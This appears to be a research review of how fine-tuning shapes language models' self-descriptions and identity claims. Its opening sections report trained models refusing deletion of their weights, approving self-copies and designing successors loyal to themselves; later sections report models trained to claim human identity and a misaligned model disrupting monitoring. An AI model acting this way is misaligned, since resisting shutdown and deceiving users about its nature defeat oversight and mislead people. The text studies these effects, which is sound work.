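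The control also shows that the training had a general effect, since even the instance version became more willing to approve copies, including copies of an unrelated model. The other four definitions also strengthened the preference for copying oneself. Versions trained on them approved copies of themselves 20 to 27 points more often than copies of an unrelated model, compared with 11 points for the instance version and 15 for the untrained models. Gemma again changed in the opposite direction. It approved copying itself in 69 per cent of answers before training and in only 3 to 12 per cent afterwards.

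In the last group of tests, the model helped design its successor. Untrained models chose a successor that takes instructions from the operator in 96 per cent of answers. The family, goal and preference versions did so in 41 to 46 per cent, and about as often chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves. The scenario leaves this choice to the model and contains no instruction about it, although Hao and Ho describe the behaviour as acting against the operator's instruction.

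Another scenario let the model set the mix of self-conceptions in its successor's training examples. The five versions increased the share given to their own self-conception in 67 to 88 per cent of answers. The instance version did this too, although under its self-conception no successor could be the same individual.

### How much the definitions already implied

Some of these results follow almost directly from the training. Under the weights definition, anything with the same weights is the model, wherever it runs, so the weights version needs only one step to identify itself with a deployment that it reads has its weights. The instance definition explicitly rules this out, so the instance version's score of 0 per cent reflects the answer it was trained to give. This test therefore measures how reliably the models apply a definition they have learned. The family version's 39 per cent probably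 understates its performance, because many of its answers called both deployments members of one lineage, and the scoring counted these as "no".

The dialogues specify when the model ends, but they don't include a reason to avoid ending. A model that refuses to end must have picked up that reason elsewhere, perhaps from the many stories in the pretraining text about people and machines that try to survive.

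Hao and Ho separately report a sixth self-conception, an "agent" version that identifies with its weights together with its tools, access and memory. Like the weights version, it is defined as ending when no copy of the weights exists. The agent version refused to delete the weights in 45 per cent of answers, compared with 71 per cent for the weights version and 53 per cent for the untrained models. If the shared end condition were enough to produce refusals, the agent and weights versions should have refused about equally often, so the refusals depend on more than what the definition logically implies. The approval of extra copies goes even further beyond the definitions, which contain nothing about whether more copies would be better.

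Hao and Ho let the models reason at length in writing before answering, which may have helped them connect the definition to the choice. Such reasoning also helps with multi-hop questions. A model can write that it is its weights, note that the plan would delete them, and then decide. It might not make this connection if it answered quickly.

The experiment has other limits. The models chose between fixed options and had no tools, so none of them actually protected or copied anything. Hao and Ho used five models but trained each version with only one random seed. They also did not train a comparison model on 1,200 dialogues about something other than identity, which would have shown how much light fine-tuning on any topic changes these choices.

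The results might also differ with preference training. Šekrst followed self-descriptions through the training stages of OLMo 2 1B. SFT made one stock completion of "As an AI language model, I don't have" about 200 times as likely. Preference training then suppressed claims that the model still made about itself after SFT, but not for every prompt. When told to set aside its guidelines, the model made one of these claims in 12 per cent of answers after SFT and in 76 per cent in the released version. A self-description installed with DPO might therefore seem stable under ordinary questions but fail under unusual ones.

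Hao and Ho show that a new self-description can affect choices it never mentions. For a renamed model, the main gap is that they report no questions about names, makers, knowledge cutoffs or abilities. It remains open whether a new self-description can also displace an old fact about the model's origin.

### Training a model to predict itself

Blandfort and Pawar studied self-descriptions that can be checked against behaviour. They asked 12 models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was no lower, at 0.28, when they were asked about AI agents in general instead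 of themselves.

They then tried to train this knowledge into four models. Each training example showed several yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The target answer was a rate they had measured in the same model beforehand.

The score is based on how much more often a model claims a behaviour when the claim requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". This gap varies more between models than the plain rate of agreement does, so it is harder to guess from general knowledge. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps for 40 categories of behaviour absent from the training data.

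| Model | Before training | After training, compared with current behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's new predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so it was partly describing itself as it was before the training. Blandfort and Pawar interpret Llama's result the same way, but in their figures Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better, possibly because its behaviour moved towards its new self-description.

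The gains were narrow. On DiscrimEval, which tests for demographic bias in decisions, the self-reports of all four models improved. For three of them, a prediction based only on other models' behaviour also improved, because fine-tuning had made these models more typical. Subtracting this effect left gains of 0.07 to 0.29. The self-reports did not consistently get better at predicting the models' capability or how much they gave in to user pressure.

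Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict a feature of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent and Qwen3-30B's from 34 to 70 per cent. The training did little to improve the models' reports about their general tendencies, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

### Why both results can hold

Hao and Ho found that a short definition affected choices in situations it never mentioned, while Blandfort and Pawar found that training on a model's own record barely carried over to other kinds of behaviour. These results are compatible because a self-description can influence what a model does without describing it accurately. Hao and Ho tested whether a model's choices fit the definition it had learned, such as "I am my weights", which doesn't have to match any measured fact. Blandfort and Pawar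 tested whether a model's predictions were correct.

The tasks also require different kinds of generalization. The weights definition and a proposal to delete the weights both mention the weights, so the model has to apply one general statement to one case. A rate of behaviour summarises answers to many different questions. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that no single run of the network represents such a rate, so fine-tuning can only add a separate fact for each kind of question. This would explain why the gains stayed narrow.

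According to the studies, training a model on statements about itself can change its behaviour. This is Hao and Ho's main finding, while Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a practical problem because a description can become outdated while the model is learning it.

Blandfort and Pawar's work also gives a reason to be cautious about Hao and Ho's results, because a choice in a written scenario resembles a statement about what the model would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that such statements predicted behaviour poorly, and that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 points lower than those of AI agents in general. Hao and Ho reduced this problem in their main test by telling the models that the operator's messages concerned real decisions, but we still don't know whether a model that refuses to have its weights deleted would do anything to protect them if it controlled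 the files.

If the company that renames Alder trains it on a general statement, such as "Birch is a new model that our own engineers built from scratch", the model might draw on it when answering questions about its maker and history. Training it on the name "Birch" alone gives it much less to reason from.

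## Changes that reach beyond the model's self-description

Hao and Ho's definitions of "I" affected models' choices fairly selectively. The effects of other training on self-description have spread much further, to invented life stories, political opinions and claims about the user. By the standards used to test model edits, these are failures of locality, because nothing in the training implied that those answers should change.

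### Models trained to stop saying they are AI

*What am I, if not an AI?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train two small chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to stop identifying as AI, without supplying a replacement identity. The training used roughly 200 prompts about identity and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge (here another language model, GPT-5.4-mini) scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

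Both models began to describe themselves as people. In most runs, Mistral described itself as a Catholic American woman called Maria, usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. When sampling was more random, the name changed to Jennifer, Sarah or Roxana, but the woman was still Catholic. Llama described a different person each time, usually a working-class American with an outdoor life. The models' answers to other questions depended on what the question assumed.

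| Question | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "What does an ordinary day look like for you?" | Maria's day | The day of a park ranger called Emily |
| "Are you artificial in any sense?" | No | No |
| "If you are not human, what are you instead?" | A house cat | Various wild animals |
| "If you are not an AI, what sort of artificial being are you?" | Rejects the premise and says it is Maria | A cyborg, with a story about how it got an implant |

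These answers do not form a consistent self-model. Maria cannot also be a house cat, and a house cat could not have written the answer. Mistral accepted the suggestion that it was not human but rejected the one that it was artificial. All the answers avoid identifying the model as an AI, which was the main thing the judge rewarded.

### What the judge rewarded and what the models added

The judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 100, and the reward combined them:

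$$r = 0.6\,a + 0.2\,e + 0.2\,c$$

Here $a$ is high when the answer avoids presenting the speaker as an AI, $e$ measures how engaging the answer is, and $c$ measures how coherent an identity it presents. In an invented example, a flat denial scores 100, 20 and 70, for a reward of 78, while a short life story scores 100, 90 and 90, for a reward of 96. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, $a$ stops mattering once all of them avoid presenting the speaker as an AI, and training then reinforces the more engaging and coherent answers.

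The reward therefore encouraged the models to present some kind of life story. Before the experimenter added the engagement score, the models mostly gave flat denials and evasive answers. But the reward did not specify a religion, a nationality or a job. Those details came from the models, the judge's taste in characters, or both, and an experiment with one judge cannot separate these sources.

The experimenter also appears to have trained each model only once. Reinforcement learning can settle on an answer that happened to score well early on, so another run might have given Mistral a different identity. Both models were small, and a more capable model might reject the claim that it is a cat as impossible.

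In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used GRPO to train five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness when asked questions such as whether they feared death. Each model's original version judged the answers. The trained models still said they were AI when asked whether they were human. Ishikawa and colleagues explain that neither the questions nor the scoring encouraged the models to claim to be human. They repeated the training with five random seeds per model, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But the separation between expressing feelings and claiming to be human was not perfect. In one published answer, Qwen3-4B explained its anxiety about ceasing to exist by calling awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human".

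Each model also had an opposite version, trained with the sign of the reward reversed. Further training of any kind can damage a model, so comparing the two versions helps to isolate the effect of the new self-description. In all five models, the version trained to express feelings scored slightly lower, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

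Larger models can invent a biography without any such training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, moved three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters away from their usual assistant character by adding a fixed vector to their internal state at every token, leaving the weights unchanged. In one test, a system prompt told Qwen3-32B that it was an economist. When asked where it came from, the model named Alibaba's Tongyi Lab without the added vector, but said it was born in São Paulo with it. When told it was a debugger, the model with the added vector called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience.

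The prompts supplied these professions, but the model added the birthplace and the name. Qwen was the most likely of the three to claim to be human. Llama claimed to be human about as often as it claimed to be some other kind of software, and Gemma rarely claimed to be human. Lu and colleagues found almost the same main differences between characters in Gemma's base model, so assistant training probably did not create them. Maria probably appeared because weakening the assistant character lets characters from the pretraining text take its place. If so, a model can stop naming its true maker when another character replaces the assistant, even though nobody edited that fact.

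### Opinions that came with the new character

The LessWrong experimenter also asked Mistral and Llama 40 questions before and after training. Five were factual, as a control, and 35 covered political and social subjects such as immigration, guns and labour. GPT-5.4-mini rated each answer from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and separately scored how direct it was. After training, both models answered more directly in every category, and their answers on most topics became more progressive.

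These two changes may have the same cause. A model that declines to take sides presumably scores near the middle, so any existing leaning shows only when it starts to answer directly. Training that rewarded engaging answers could have stopped the model from declining, regardless of the biography it adopted.

The biography could still have contributed to the shift. Mistral usually began its answers to these questions with details about itself, so Maria's life was already part of the text when it gave an opinion. One way to test this would be to give the original Mistral the same life story in a system prompt and ask it the 35 questions again. If its answers moved just as far, the story alone could explain the shift. Having a different judge rate the answers would also help, since GPT-5.4-mini had already shaped the models' style during training.

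### Measuring contradictions in repeated answers

Maria and the house cat were answers to different questions. Graham and colleagues measured a more basic inconsistency, in which a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again.

A coherent model may give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous and it interprets it differently each time, or if it has no preference between two options. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Some are about the model itself, such as which tools it has, and others are requests for advice, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers.

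They put each question to each model 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups, so that answers in the same group were compatible with each other. A model that declined to answer every time counted as consistent. They then calculated the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of answers in group $k$ and the logarithm is natural. If all 20 answers are compatible, $H$ is 0. Suppose instead that 10 answers to "Who are you?" fall into one group, 5 into a second and 5 into a third:

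$$H = -(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.25\log 0.25 + 0.25\log 0.25) \approx 1.04$$

The exponential $e^H$ converts $H$ into an effective number of equally common positions, here about 2.8. This is slightly below 3 because one group is larger than the others. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, $H$ is about 0.20, which corresponds to 1.2 positions.

Across 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average entropy was 0.06, or 1.06 effective positions per question. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher. The version trained on insecure code, which had given five incompatible accounts of who it was, averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. Most of the questions were not about identity, so its inconsistency extended far beyond its self-description.

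Some of this model's answers also included invented claims, such as that it could browse the web for fresher answers or that it was designed to write romance. Graham and colleagues stress that such absurd claims were unusual.

Part of the inconsistency could come from a loss of general ability, because the insecure-code model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94 to 78 per cent. Lost ability cannot be the whole explanation, since other fine-tuned models became inconsistent without losing accuracy. The choice of questions may also favour the commercial models, because the answers the researchers consider clear-cut resemble those that developers train models to give.

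### Why "Hitler" is not the model's identity

One of these models, the version of GPT-4.1 trained on Hitler's biography, answers "Hitler" as readily to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". Earlier researchers had asked such a model for its name, its parents' names, its birthplace and its doctor's name, and concluded that it had adopted Hitler's identity.

The earlier questions could not distinguish between a model that believes it is Hitler and one that training has made more likely to mention anything connected with Hitler, whatever the question. Under either explanation, the model should give Hitler's name when asked for its own. The explanations differ for "Who am I?", because a model that believes it is Hitler has no reason to think the user is Hitler too. The observed answers fit the second explanation, in which training has linked the name to questions about identity in general. General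 confusion is an unlikely cause, because the model had lost no accuracy in mathematics.

Research on the internal effects of fine-tuning makes this kind of association plausible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal states of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on random web text. Even on the first few words, the average difference revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for making cakes. The training had constantly pushed the model towards baking, even where it was irrelevant. The experiments did not include the Hitler model, but a constant push of this kind would lead it to bring up Hitler whether the question was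 about itself or the user.

The same paper found that adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the bias, though sometimes the model then learned the intended content less well. Graham and colleagues tried something similar with two models trained on economics answers that leaned politically left or right. Adding one ordinary example for every economics example brought the models' consistency back to the original model's level. Adding written reasoning to the training answers of other models, including the Hitler model, helped less and left them well short of that level. The researchers ran only a few trials of each remedy.

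Adding ordinary data may not be enough to fix a model's confusion about its identity. Graham and colleagues also trained a version on mostly ordinary examples, with Hitler's biography appearing only after a particular trigger in the prompt. When the trigger was present, the model still confused itself with the user. It could learn from the ordinary examples when to bring up Hitler, but those examples contained no evidence about whose name it was.

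### Harmful training and the answer to "Who are you?"

Training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* examined how this affects a model's stated identity by asking each model "Who are you?" 100 times and grouping answers with similar wording.

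After harmful training, most models gave less accurate and more varied answers. These fell into many groups, compared with one or two for the original models. The training examples had not given the models a new name. This pattern suggests that the training weakened the existing identity without replacing it with another consistent one.

Only GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code kept its answers largely intact. But when the researchers told it to respond in a Python string, its answers showed the disturbance too. This instruction makes the conversation look more like the code it was trained on. Testing with only the plain question could therefore miss the change.

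The researchers also tested whether models could recognise their own writing. Each model had to identify which of two summaries of a news article was its own and which was Claude's. After harmful training, accuracy fell to about the 50 per cent expected from guessing in every case but one. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code also did worse on this test, even though it could still state its identity.

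To test whether a disturbed identity contributes to harmful behaviour, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on the summary task with random answers about which summary was theirs. Both models became more misaligned, whether this training came before or after the harmful training. The result is consistent with a causal role for identity, although training on random answers could also have disrupted other abilities.

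In another experiment, researchers asked a harmful version of GPT-4.1 about itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on those answers alone. The new model was slightly more misaligned overall than the harmful model. The increase appeared in written scenarios where it could disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. Training only on statements about the self thus changed the model's choices in these scenarios. However, the content of the statements may not be the cause, because text written by a model can pass on that model's traits through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning.

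### Models that describe their new behaviour correctly

A model's self-description can sometimes change to match its new behaviour without any training on self-description. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars over a guaranteed 50. The examples never used words such as "risk" or "safe". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97 per cent of the time. A version trained to take the safer options always answered "cautious". Betley and colleagues call this behavioural self-awareness, meaning a model's ability to state a pattern in its behaviour without seeing examples of it in the prompt.

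There was a similar result with a more complicated behaviour. In a game called Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without revealing the aim. GPT-4o models trained on successful games could identify their secret word more than 90 per cent of the time, although the trained player never says it. The models did less well on questions about the purpose of the game.

At first, the risk-seeking model had some of the Hitler model's problem. When asked about "my friend Lucy", it tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Betley and colleagues then added questions about six other people's choices to the training data, with the answers an unmodified GPT-4o would give. This almost completely stopped the spread to others, including people who were not in the training data, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

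Unlike ordinary filler, the added examples contain the same kind of question about someone else. For the company that renames Alder, the equivalent would be dialogues in which a user asks "Who am I?" or asks for another assistant's name. These would give the model evidence that "Birch" is its own name and not the name of everyone in the conversation.

Models can also learn to separate themselves from a named character. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to steer conversations towards one secret word as itself and another when told to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", an invented name. When asked which of the two was more likely to steer towards a given word, the fine-tuned models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.82.

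Betley and colleagues found it easier to teach the models about Quanta-Lingua than about themselves. When the wrong option was a tempting invented name such as "RingBot", the models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 if it was Quanta-Lingua but only 0.18 if it was "you". Without the training, both figures were 0.01. They suggest this is because a model already has firm ideas about itself and none about Quanta-Lingua. For the same reason, an assistant could be slow to revise what it says about its maker.

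A model can describe itself correctly without having a connected self-model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change, such as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state, could largely reproduce this ability. The effect was specific to the subject of the training. A single shift towards boldness could make a model both choose risky options and call itself bold, which would explain why it initially called Lucy risk-seeking too.

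The accuracy of a model's self-reports also depends on what the model learned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. They gave each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled. To measure behaviour, they asked 350 other questions ten times each and kept the most harmful answer to each.

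| Training data | Chose the harmful AI's description (%) | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Bad security advice | 0 | 97 |
| Bad legal advice | 0 | 92 |

The three versions in the first row described themselves correctly, while the other three gave harmful answers but chose the description of the well-behaved AI every time. The insecure-code version also usually disowned its harmful writing. When it had to choose between its own answer and a substitute, it picked its own 14 per cent of the time if that answer was harmful, compared with 97 per cent if it was harmless.

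*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models generally rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training. These self-reports were weaker and less consistent in models trained on code than in models trained on wrong trivia answers.

These results are compatible with scattered answers to "Who are you?". *Self-Modeling Interventions* also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial and bad medical advice, two of the datasets that led Weckauff and colleagues' models to almost always choose the harmful description. A model can answer an open question with any number of names and life stories, but to choose between two descriptions it needs only a general sense of being harmful or harmless, which it can have without a settled name.

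Weckauff and colleagues' early analysis of the models' internal states suggests why behaviour and self-report can change separately. In every version, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked the model's assessment of itself, so training could move a model along one direction while barely moving it along the other.

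## Whether a trained identity holds across wording, language and challenge

Most developers train their chat models to give a particular name, yet some released models give another model's name when the question changes. These errors show how well a trained identity generalizes. They also come closest to a natural test of whether a model's name and maker are linked, since researchers can check whether a model that gets its name wrong also gets its maker wrong.

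### Asking 190 models who they are

In 2026, a researcher asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", without a system prompt. Each model answered every question five times in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese), for a total of 320 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the name or maker given in each answer.

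About 60 per cent of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once. About 8 per cent of all answers gave a wrong name, but the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers, so a minority of models produced most of the errors. The 60 per cent figure makes errors seem more common than they are, because even a rare error has many chances to appear in 320 answers. A model that gave a wrong name in 0.3 per cent of answers would have a 62 per cent chance of doing so at least once, if its errors were independent. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026), an earlier survey of 102 models, made only 56 requests per model and found that a little over a third of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

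Companies that host models sometimes add a system prompt that the user never sees, which could supply or hide an identity. The researcher checked for this by sending very short messages, such as "hi", and excluding hosts that counted more tokens than the message needed. This check can miss added text. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found five models that correctly gave the current date even though their hosts billed only 11 or 12 tokens for the question.

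*Data Explorer*, from ZenMux, a company that resells access to models, covers 48 models in ten languages. The models named the right maker in 84.5 per cent of 50,700 answers and a different maker in 8.2 per cent. In the rest, they gave no identity or refused to answer. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro made no errors. A newer model can be less reliable than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named DeepSeek in 96.6 per cent of answers, while the later V4.1-Flash did so in 8.4 per cent and named OpenAI in 77.1 per cent.

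### Changes of wording and language

The questions in both datasets are short and direct, so they only lightly test whether a trained identity holds across paraphrases. *RealityTest*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that real users would vary the wording much more. It studied a related question, whether models admit to being AI. When 784 people wrote or spoke their own questions, only 31 per cent were direct. The wording explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in whether models disclosed that they were AI, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 per cent.

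The names models gave varied widely with the language of the question. In the sweep of 190 models, English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese questions the most. Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. ZenMux found even larger gaps. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of five models named the right maker.

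| Model | English | Chinese (simplified) | Chinese (traditional) | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent hy3-preview | 59 | 98 | 65 | 6 | 1 |
| ByteDance Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 57 | 97 | 71 | 66 | 10 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 67 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |

The three Chinese companies' models did best in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, presumably because their developers concentrated the identity training on it. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst in simplified Chinese and hardly ever failed in traditional Chinese, although the two scripts write the same language. A model that had learned who made it as a single fact, available in any language, should not show such gaps. Qin and colleagues found similar gaps when they edited ordinary facts in one language and asked about them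 in another.

A perfect score in English is weak evidence that a renamed model will use its new name in Korean, where it could still give the old name or a third one.

### Stable and scattered wrong names

Some models that gave a wrong name nearly always gave the same one. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 misidentified themselves in the sweep, they said they were Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Instruction-tuned versions of OLMo nearly always said they were ChatGPT when they gave a wrong name, even though Ai2's identity dialogues for OLMo 2 include a denial of being ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of answers, but its wrong answers were spread over more than a dozen identities, and the most common one accounted for less than half of them.

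If a model gives the same wrong name each time, this suggests that training has linked the assistant to another model's identity. If the names vary, this suggests that the model has no settled identity and names a plausible assistant each time, much as Graham and colleagues' fine-tuned models contradicted themselves on resampling. The difference matters for an identity edit, because the new name has to replace a stable wrong name but has little to replace when the answers vary.

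Wei (2026), in *Who Am I?*, found both stable and shifting identity claims in a test of five models running on local computers. One model insisted that it was Claude and invented a consistent story about running on Anthropic's infrastructure. Another alternately identified itself as Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen within a single conversation.

### Suggesting a name

The sweep also included leading questions in English and Chinese. The researcher asked each model "Are you X?" for ten real assistants, leaving out the model's own family, and for three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. The invented names serve as controls because no model has learned anything about them, so a model that says yes to one is probably inclined to say yes to any name.

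Models accepted "Qwen" most often, followed by "Claude", "ChatGPT" and "DeepSeek". Almost none accepted "Mistral" or "Llama". A general tendency to agree would have raised the figures for those two names as well, so the models must have been responding partly to the name itself. When nobody suggested a name, most wrong answers were ChatGPT or Claude. Models may have accepted "Qwen" most often partly because other companies build their own models from it, and for those models "yes" can be close to the truth.

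A question can also assume an identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash "Which version of Claude are you?", and both answered Claude 2.0. Researchers testing a renamed model should therefore include questions that assume its old name and report the results separately from those for open questions.

### Whether the name and the maker go wrong together

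Within a single answer, a model's false name and the maker it gives appear to match. In the sample answers published with the two surveys, whenever an answer gives both a false name and a maker, the maker matches the name, such as Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the two match across all answers. A name already written in an answer also makes the model more likely to give the matching maker.

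Separate questions remove that help, and a model can then give a name and a developer that don't match. In the earlier survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, when asked for its name in Chinese. When asked in Chinese which company developed it, it said DeepSeek. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) reports a test of seven models in which GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten runs but named OpenAI as its creator in 2 of 14. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs, but when asked about its creator, it named nobody in 14 of 15 runs and OpenAI in the other.

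The oldest systematic study found a similar pattern. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions and found that seven misreported their identity. Of the cases of misreporting, 63 per cent involved a wrong creator and almost none involved a wrong name. Li and colleagues suggest that developers had already fixed the much-publicised problem of wrong names. If so, the fix often did not correct what the models said about their creator.

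So a model can state the right name and the wrong maker, or two different wrong makers, depending on the question. We would expect this if training had taught the answers separately. But the numbers are small, and none of these models had just been edited to change only its name. A better comparison would take the models in the sweep that stably call themselves Claude in some language and check how often each names Anthropic when asked only for its maker. The raw answers are public, so this would require no new experiments. ZenMux's figures aren't enough for this comparison because they classify answers only by maker.

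Giving a model a different name in its system prompt also changes some of its other answers. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports an experiment in which one added line assigned a model a different identity. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and identity, the model accepted the identity at least 90 per cent of the time, and the knowledge cutoffs that models claimed changed to match. GLM answered questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China openly 17 per cent of the time by default and 85 per cent when told that it was Claude. Describing its developer as a Western laboratory was enough to raise the rate to between 62 and 81 per cent.

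Lehr and colleagues found a similar effect on word associations. They asked GPT-4o to match "GPT" or "Gemini" to a list of good and bad words. Without a system prompt, it showed no clear preference. It favoured GPT in 94 per cent of matches when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2 per cent when told it was Gemini.

These models evidently link a name to a cutoff and a way of answering. But a name trained into the weights may have less effect than one given in the prompt, as with edits to ordinary facts.

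### Holding an answer under challenge

If a model believes what it says about itself, its answer should also hold up when challenged, as Slocum and colleagues require of any implanted fact. The earlier survey informally tested this by asking some models that had misidentified themselves how they knew who they were, and what they would say if told their real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had named Google, corrected itself at once. Kimi K2.5 was sceptical in one run, but in another it said it would have to take the correction seriously because it could not inspect its own weights. Kimi K2 Thinking was firm despite having misidentified itself, replying that its identity "isn't a belief I hold that could be changed by persuasion".

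Correct answers can also be fragile. Li and colleagues cite a report about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes, then denied that Google had developed it, and maintained both claims when the user switched to English.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) examined longer conversations with 16 models. The opening prompts hide a question about the model's name, its company or the company's country inside a story, a puzzle or an image. If the model avoids answering, a second model asks up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A judge model then reads the whole conversation. Some models almost never claimed a false identity, while others did so in most conversations. In the three model families with two versions, the later version was more consistent about its identity.

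The follow-up questions come only after an evasive reply, so STEMMA mostly measures what a model says when pressed for an answer. It does not show whether a model that has given its correct name will keep it when the user disagrees. Some prompts also ask the model to work out an answer from clues, and a model that gives a false identity there may be playing along. AISI did vary the length of conversations and found no consistent effect on whether models admitted to being an AI. After 20 more turns, the same model could become more likely to admit it on some subjects and less likely on others.

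### Where the wrong names come from

A model can name itself correctly even when its host has mislabelled it. Parikh tested a host that advertised Llama 4 Maverick and found that the model it served correctly called itself Gemma 4. Parikh established the model's identity partly from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound", which don't mention identity. Each model has its own pattern of favourite answers, and 40 answers were enough to identify the right model among 94 candidates 92.5 per cent of the time.

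Hosting can also change what the same model says. In the sweep, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's Vertex service than through Anthropic's own. Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude on 17 July 2026 but had stopped doing so three days later. The experimenters suspect a fix on the company's servers, so the weights may not have changed.

When an error does come from training, the most popular explanation is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. If those outputs include "I'm Claude", the new model can learn to say it too. People have suspected this since at least December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges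 with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

Kimi's stable claim to be Claude fits this account, but its style fits less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 per cent of responses to one set of scenarios. Kimi K3, which sometimes claimed to be Claude unprompted, used them in 11 per cent, whether or not the prompt told it that it was Claude. GLM, which always gave its own name, went from 12 to 42 per cent when told that it was Claude. One commenter on that study pointed out that a developer who trained on Claude's outputs could have replaced the name throughout, so a correct name does not rule out distillation.

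Li and colleagues rejected copying as the cause of the identity errors because the confused models' outputs differed from those of the models they claimed to be. Their measure compares how often texts use each part of speech. A large difference is evidence that two products don't run the same model, but a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT.

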